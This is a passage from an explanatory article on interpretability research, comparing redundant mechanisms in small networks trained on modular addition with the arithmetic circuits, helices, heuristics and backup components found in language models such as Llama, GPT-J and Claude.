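When Zhong and colleagues isolated each accompanying circle in the trained network, the formula explained more than 97% of the variance in the logits. But the three circles together reached an accuracy of only 16.7%. Even an exact accompanying circle could not do the task alone, because for p = 59 it would rank the right answer first for 30 of the 59 possible differences between a and b, and last for the other 29.

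### Are the accompanying circles leftovers?

Zhong and colleagues report that the accompanying circles play no significant role in the finished network, because the main circles achieve 99.7% without them. This seems to contradict the 91.4% from circle isolation. The two figures come from different procedures. Isolation keeps the three main circles and deletes everything else in the embedding. An appendix gives 99.7% as the accuracy after deleting only the accompanying circles, which leaves in place whatever lies outside all six. The paper also reports 100% accuracy with only the six circles. Together these results make up a complete deletion test:

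| | Rest of the embedding kept | Rest of the embedding deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanying circles kept | 100% | 100% |
| Accompanying circles deleted | 99.7% | 91.4% |

Deleting the rest of the embedding causes no errors, and deleting the accompanying circles makes the network get about 10 of the 3,481 pairs wrong. Deleting both makes it get about 300 wrong. By the definitions above, the accompanying circles and the rest of the embedding are largely redundant with each other. Single deletions can hide this redundancy, since the 99.7% accuracy without the accompanying circles would suggest that they contribute almost nothing. The test covers only one network, and Zhong and colleagues do not describe what the rest of its embedding contains.

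They conjecture that the accompanying circles are left over from training. In this account, the main circles form from favourable starting weights, and accompanying circles then grow to cover the opposite pairs. Weight decay later prunes the network until the accompanying circles hardly matter, although they remain visible in the embedding. As evidence, they cite a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, in which deleting an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, a larger drop than in the finished network.

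One early snapshot is weak evidence that the accompanying circles are leftovers. Deleting them might cause a smaller drop later in training because other parts of the embedding have become able to replace them, even if the circles still contribute as much as before. Repeating all four deletions at several points in one training run would distinguish the two explanations. If the circles are leftovers, deleting them should matter less and less as training continues, even with the rest of the embedding gone.

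### Extra frequencies under dropout

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so it should directly reward spare capacity. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers for p = 113 with dropout in place of weight decay, three at each setting. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the embedding was across frequencies. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. For comparison, the last row of the table shows six networks they trained with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the pairs.

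| Training | Key frequencies | Gini coefficient of the embedding | Variance in logits explained by key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, a fifth of neurons off | 8, 8 and 9 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 71% to 74% |
| Dropout, half of neurons off | 5, 6 and 7 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 86% to 89% |
| Weight decay | 2 to 5 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 64% to 99% |

The five networks with the standard settings had three to five key frequencies. The dropout networks therefore had more on average, though both ranges include five. Their embeddings were also much less concentrated. Nanda and colleagues suggest two causes: training that was too short and an inherent need for redundancy under dropout.

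The table fits short training better than a need for spare copies. Switching off half the neurons produced fewer additional frequencies than switching off a fifth, but if the need for spare copies were the cause, it should have produced more. The networks with a fifth of their neurons off also had test losses of 0.2 to 0.45, which suggests that they hadn't finished training. With only three networks per setting, this is weak evidence either way.

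Removing weight decay could also have preserved the additional frequencies. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, all frequencies survived without weight decay, and fewer survived as weight decay increased. The comparison is imperfect, however, because those networks did not generalize without weight decay. Training with both dropout and weight decay would help separate their effects.

Dropout deletes neurons, and each frequency is spread over many of them. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, 44 neurons served frequency 14. Having more neurons for each frequency can protect a network against dropout without adding frequencies. Testing whether the additional frequencies are redundant would require deleting them from the trained network, singly and in groups. Nanda and colleagues do not report such a test.

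### Spare neurons within one algorithm

Sager and colleagues did run such deletion tests on neurons. They compared their ordinary network for addition modulo 31 with the version that ran the same algorithm but whose weight updates they had equalized across neurons. In the ordinary network, about 84 of the 256 first-layer neurons had almost no influence on the next layer, while the equalized network used nearly all of them. They also found that dropout spreads the computation over more neurons.

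| Test on the first layer | Ordinary training | Equalized updates |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons deleted, weakest first, before accuracy falls below 90% | 62% | 20% |

The two tests seem to conflict over which network has more spare capacity because they measure different kinds of it. The equalized network spreads its computation across many active neurons, so it can lose more of its important ones. The ordinary network has many idle neurons, which an experimenter can delete without hurting performance, but they don't compensate for the loss of active ones.

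Neurons that are idle on one task can still help a network learn another. When Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on subtraction, the ordinary one reached 90% accuracy after about 640 epochs. The equalized one took about 1,540, no faster than a new network. In separate runs, removing the idle neurons from the ordinary network before retraining left its accuracy on addition unchanged but increased the time it took to learn subtraction from 652 epochs to 1,204.

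## What untidy small networks suggest about language models

Idle neurons in an addition network can help it learn subtraction later, and a language model has to learn a great many tasks with one set of weights. Language models predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. They are too large for anyone to follow the whole computation, so it would help if small networks showed what to expect in them. The argument that they do has two premises and a conclusion:

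1. Small networks can keep a mixture of mechanisms when regularization, data or training time falls short.
2. Developers train language models under such conditions.
3. Language models should therefore contain mixtures too.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a similar connection. They treat grokking as a first sign that next-token prediction can produce more than surface statistics, and they argue that general mechanisms in language models coexist with simpler rules of thumb. However, the networks that grokked addition learned from tables of sums. They are evidence of what training can produce, but training on ordinary text may produce something different.

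Small networks can contain a mixture of mechanisms, but not all of them do. Nanda and colleagues found no sign of a general rule in the transformer they trained without weight decay, and most of Ootani's runs near the data threshold ended with one mechanism. A language model might therefore contain no mixture even if it were trained under closely matching conditions.

### How language model training differs

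The standard addition network went through its roughly 3,800 training pairs 40,000 times, whereas language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. Much of the small network's cleanup happened after it had fitted its examples. A language model never fits its text that well, because nobody can predict every next word, so it is unclear what stopping before cleanup would mean for a language model.

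Memorization is also less useful when a model sees each text only once, because a stored answer lowers the loss later only if the same text or fact comes up again. Some passages do recur, and Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that language models memorize fragments of their training text word for word. Short facts recur too. There are only 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, fewer than the 12,769 problems in the standard small network's task, and a large share of the web probably contains many of them repeatedly. It can contain only a tiny fraction of the sums of ten-digit numbers. How well the comparison between small networks and language models holds therefore depends on the skill.

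Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in language models too, but they point out that efficiency is harder to define there because no mechanism predicts the training text perfectly. Language models also learn many skills at once, and sharing mechanisms between skills could make redundant ones harder to remove. If a mechanism is superfluous for one task but necessary for another, weight decay cannot remove it without raising the loss.

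How much the circuits for different tasks overlap depends on the size of the parts compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures this overlap for six tasks by dividing the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the Gemma-2 models, one method of finding circuits gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between any two tasks when the parts were whole components. When the parts were individual neurons, the overlap was at most 0.12 in any model. Weight decay could therefore still prune neurons for one task without much damage to the others.

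A more serious difference is the range of available mechanisms. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of grokking relies on there being nothing between memorization and an efficient general rule. Test performance jumps because of this gap. A language model may have many options in between, such as a rule that works only for even numbers or only for sums in a certain range. Training could then move through these partial rules gradually, without a distinct cleanup phase, and might end with many partial rules instead of a general rule and leftover memorized answers.

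The second premise is therefore only loosely true. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives another reason to expect mixtures, based on the transformer's architecture. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which all later layers can read. Partial or conflicting answers can coexist in this total unless a later component cancels one of them. This would also be true of a perfectly regularized model, so finding a mixture in a language model does not show that it arose for the same reasons as in small networks.

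### Rough size and last digit

Researchers can compare small networks and language models most directly on arithmetic. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found two parallel paths for it. *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method they used. They replace the model's neuron layers with a more interpretable substitute, trained to approximate those layers, and then trace which parts of the substitute contribute to a given output.

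Queloz and Beckmann describe the result for 36 + 59. One path estimates that the sum is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. The two closest numbers ending in 5 are 95, which is 3 away from the estimate, and 85, which is 7 away, so combining the paths gives 95. In general, the estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction without changing the answer.

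These mechanisms are complementary, because neither path can give the answer alone. A stored table of last digits could be part of the best available solution rather than a sign of unfinished training. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and under the efficiency theory, memorization can permanently remain the more efficient solution when a task has so few inputs.

The substitute only approximates the original model, and whatever it fails to reproduce goes into error terms that researchers cannot interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead examines the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly. Across 10,000 addition problems, it identifies individual neurons that track the last digit of the sum, others that track the tens digit, and others that track different remainders, such as whether the sum is odd. These features are therefore not an artefact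 of the substitute, at least in this second model, but finding them does not show that Llama combines them in the same way as Claude.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles like those in small networks. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion weights, add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly.

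They propose that the models represent a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and the coordinates of a on four circles,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here T is the period, the distance after which a circle repeats. For example, 6, 36 and 96 share a position on the circle with T = 10 because they have the same last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalized helix.

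To test it, they used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, inserted values for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The model's own values raised it by 8.34. Values calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for this task, and more than general-purpose summaries of the same size.

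GPT-J computes a + b in several stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure a Clock algorithm. Their evidence shows that the model computes the angle of the sum, but the Pizza algorithm also ends with that angle. They could not isolate the multiplication that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. They also say that the Clock might be "one method of an ensemble", partly because the helix for a + b accounted for less of the computation in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

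### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion about nearly the same models. It analyzed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

They first used activation patching to find the circuit in each model that matters for arithmetic. When they replaced everything outside this circuit in Llama3-8B with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, by a measure based on the correct answer's logit. Then they looked at which problems activated the circuit's most influential neurons. For 226 − 68 = 158, one active neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each active neuron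 raises the right answer's logit a little, and together they make it the highest.

Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most influential neurons to at least one such heuristic. They then deleted all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems to which that heuristic applied fell by 29% on average, from 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The remaining heuristics could therefore often make up for the missing one. Deleting neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a problem did much more damage.

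More heuristic neurons applied to the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the models' mistakes. But together, the neurons contributed slightly less to the correct logit on the problems it got wrong. Such a model resembles a small network with narrow margins.

Pythia's training snapshots are public, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, as happens in grokking. They examined snapshots from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000 and found that the final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier snapshot, neurons that served the same heuristics at the end of training provided 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average, and the other neurons slowly lost influence. Deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every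 snapshot, which suggests that no competing mechanism contributed much.

This is a slow turnover among similar parts, unlike the cleanup in modular addition. However, the analysis starts at step 23,000 because Pythia could not do arithmetic well before then, so it would miss any earlier phase of pure memorization.

### Months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of the prediction from small networks. Earlier work had shown that language models represent months and weekdays as points on circles, and small transformers add on circles too. These findings gave reason to expect that a language model would answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six places around a circle of 12 months.

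Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, calculates 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 into February.

They showed this by identifying the few directions in the model's internal values that carry the result, then swapping the values along those directions between prompts. When they inserted the result of the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Inserting the results of two questions about months could produce different numbers even when the questions had the same answer. If the sums were 9 and 21, for example, the model output 9 and 21, although both mean September. Conversely, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months led to the answer February, and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answered these questions correctly without intervention.

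The circles of months and weekdays did exist, but in the wrong place for this calculation. The model combined the two inputs in layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. A circle for the answer appeared reliably there only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

The addition itself depended heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Deleting them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. All the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except one for hours. The 28 neurons fell into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the groups' outputs together identified the sum.

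Llama has a mechanism for ordinary addition that it can reuse, whereas a network trained only on addition modulo 12 does not. Llama's training data also probably contained far more ordinary sums than questions about months. The experiment tested only this model on addition questions, so other models may solve the same questions differently.

### Where the accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the same two models use no robust algorithm. Part of this disagreement is about how to describe what the neurons do. A neuron that responds when the sum is a multiple of 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with other neurons of period 5 it can form a wave. Similarly, nobody could recognize the Pizza algorithm in a small network from a single neuron. So finding neurons with simple patterns is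 weak evidence against an algorithm.

Other neurons fit the helix less well. A wave with a period of 100 that peaks between 150 and 180 must also peak between 250 and 280, so a neuron that responds only to the first range needs another explanation. The two groups also tested different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and noticed that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, while Nikankin and colleagues included larger numbers. Both descriptions are incomplete even for the problems they were tested on. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, they recovered about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

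The number of neurons involved also varies widely.

| Study | Model | Neurons kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 4,587 across the model, or 1% | correct on 80% of the problems tested |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | about 200 in each of 16 layers, for one operation | nearly all of the circuit's performance |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 in layer 18, with all other layers intact | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |

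These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Feucht and colleagues counted only the neurons that compute the sum in one layer, while the other counts include neurons that turn the sum into an answer. The 28 neurons are therefore a central part of the mechanism, but far from all of it.

The single adder in Llama is also compatible with the two paths in Claude. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors came from problems with two large numbers. They suspect they missed some neurons with long periods. Short periods determine the last digit and long ones the rough size, so a set of circles could do what both paths do. As with Clock and Pizza, whether this counts as a single algorithm or several heuristics depends on how alike two mechanisms must be to count as the same.

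### Backup after a deletion

Deleting one part at a time can hide redundancy in small networks, and in language models it can also change what the remaining parts do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found an early example in 2022 in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers deleted these heads, others that had been largely inactive started copying the name instead.

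The two groups of heads would count as redundant in a deletion test. In the intact model, however, the backup heads contribute little, so the network has one active mechanism and a reserve that becomes active when the first is deleted, rather than two mechanisms running at once.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking what sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first is the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The second is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

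Deleting a layer should usually lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since deletion removes that contribution and may disrupt later layers too. For most layers and prompts the drop was smaller, which means that something later in the model had made up part of the loss. In one example, when the researchers removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this kind of repair the Hydra effect. The logit still falls on average, so the repair is only partial. The researchers had trained this model without dropout, so a network can develop backups without the incentive that dropout provides.

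A backup accounts for only part of the recovered logit. Some later neuron layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was deleted. As an invented example, suppose an attention layer contributes 3 to the logit, a later attention layer 1, and a later neuron layer −1, for a total of 3. After the first layer is deleted, the later attention layer contributes 2 and the neuron layer −0.3, for a total of 1.7. The logit falls by only 1.3, although the deleted layer had contributed 3. Of the 1.7 difference, 1 comes from the later attention layer contributing more and 0.7 from the neuron layer lowering the logit less.

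Normalization can produce a similar effect without any change in the other layers. Before Chinchilla calculates its logits, it divides the final residual stream by its overall size. Deleting a component usually reduces this size, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If the deleted part is at right angles to the rest and accounts for 19% of the squared size, the remaining size is √0.81 = 0.9 of the original. Every remaining contribution is then multiplied by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which could look like repair.

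This effect alone cannot explain the examples above. Normalization enlarges all contributions by the same factor, but in the published Chinchilla examples, the contribution of one later attention layer grew substantially while those of the others hardly changed. In GPT-2, the backup heads had contributed very little, and multiplying a very small contribution by 1.11 leaves it very small. Later components therefore changed what they computed in both cases. Normalization would be the simpler explanation for small amounts of repair spread over many layers.

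It is less clear that the later layer does the same work as the deleted one. McGrath and colleagues measured the later layer's effect on the logits and note that it might or might not also replace information the deleted layer supplied to other layers. They suggest deleting several layers together to find out.

### Several circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues argue that several nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 can each perform the same task, and that this is part of the model's normal operation. This is a stronger claim than that the model has backup mechanisms. They described the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between its components and searched for a small set of connections that could complete the name sentences with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

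The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. Twenty such searches produced more circuits with little overlap. One circuit had three connections, and the researchers could still find another working circuit after excluding any one of them.

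These results show that each circuit is sufficient, but not that the two are redundant in the intact model, because deleting either one made the model fail. With the first circuit removed, the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. With the second removed instead, it chose the right name 45.8% of the time.

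Several explanations are possible. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both circuits, or the connections outside them may disrupt whatever survives. The search also favours this outcome because it rewards sets of connections whose removal harms performance. With so many connections to choose from, it might assemble a working circuit that the intact model does not use in that form.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish compositional polyphony, in which several mechanisms contribute and none is enough alone, from realisational polyphony, in which several circuits can each do the task. The two paths in Claude are a good example of the first. Queloz and Beckmann cite the circuits of Chen and colleagues as evidence for the second, but the failed deletions make this example uncertain.

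### Which predictions held

Work on small networks correctly suggested that a language model might add with several circles, each resolving ambiguities the others leave. In Llama, two neurons with a period of 2 indicate whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues deleted only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. In modular addition, a second key frequency likewise resolves ambiguities the first leaves.

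A small network can also contain a correct computation and still give a wrong answer, as in the networks of Liu and Lu, where memorized labels masked an almost complete rule. Llama often gives the wrong month for questions such as "What is twenty months after October?", where the correct sum is 30. In 63% of the swaps from questions it had answered incorrectly, the researchers could still recover the correct sum. Llama had failed to convert the sum into a month, so the cause differed from that in the small networks. A result by Rai and colleagues (2025), cited by Queloz and Beckmann, is a closer parallel. Some language models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

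Results from small networks did not predict three findings about language models. The first is which circles a language model uses. The periods in language models match decimal notation, whereas the key frequencies in networks trained on modular addition differ from one random start to the next. The second is that a model converts months into ordinary numbers. A network trained on one task has no other skill it could reuse in this way. The third is that some components become active only after others are lost. A network with one layer has few later components that could compensate for a deletion.

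Architecture may influence the choice of algorithm in language models as it does in small ones. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, so they can directly perform the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 addition neurons read one input through the first sum and the other input through the second. On ordinary addition, all 28 mixed both inputs in both sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these multiplying neurons are why their account fits Llama less well than GPT-J, but comparing the two trained models cannot isolate this cause because they differ in many other ways.

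The claim about causes remains the least tested part of the argument. Feucht and colleagues tested whether a mechanism from small networks reappears in a language model, but not whether weak regularization, scarce data or short training produces mixtures there. The other arithmetic studies, which analyzed models that others had already trained, did not test this either. The Pythia snapshots come closest because they vary the length of training, but only within a single run. Nikankin and colleagues leave open whether regularization would lead a model away from its early heuristics.

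A direct test would be to train several language models on the same text with different amounts of weight decay. The text would include some addition problems once, some many times, and some with the same wrong answer each time. If language models behave like the small networks, those trained with strong weight decay should solve new problems without reproducing the wrong answers, while those trained with weak weight decay should do both.
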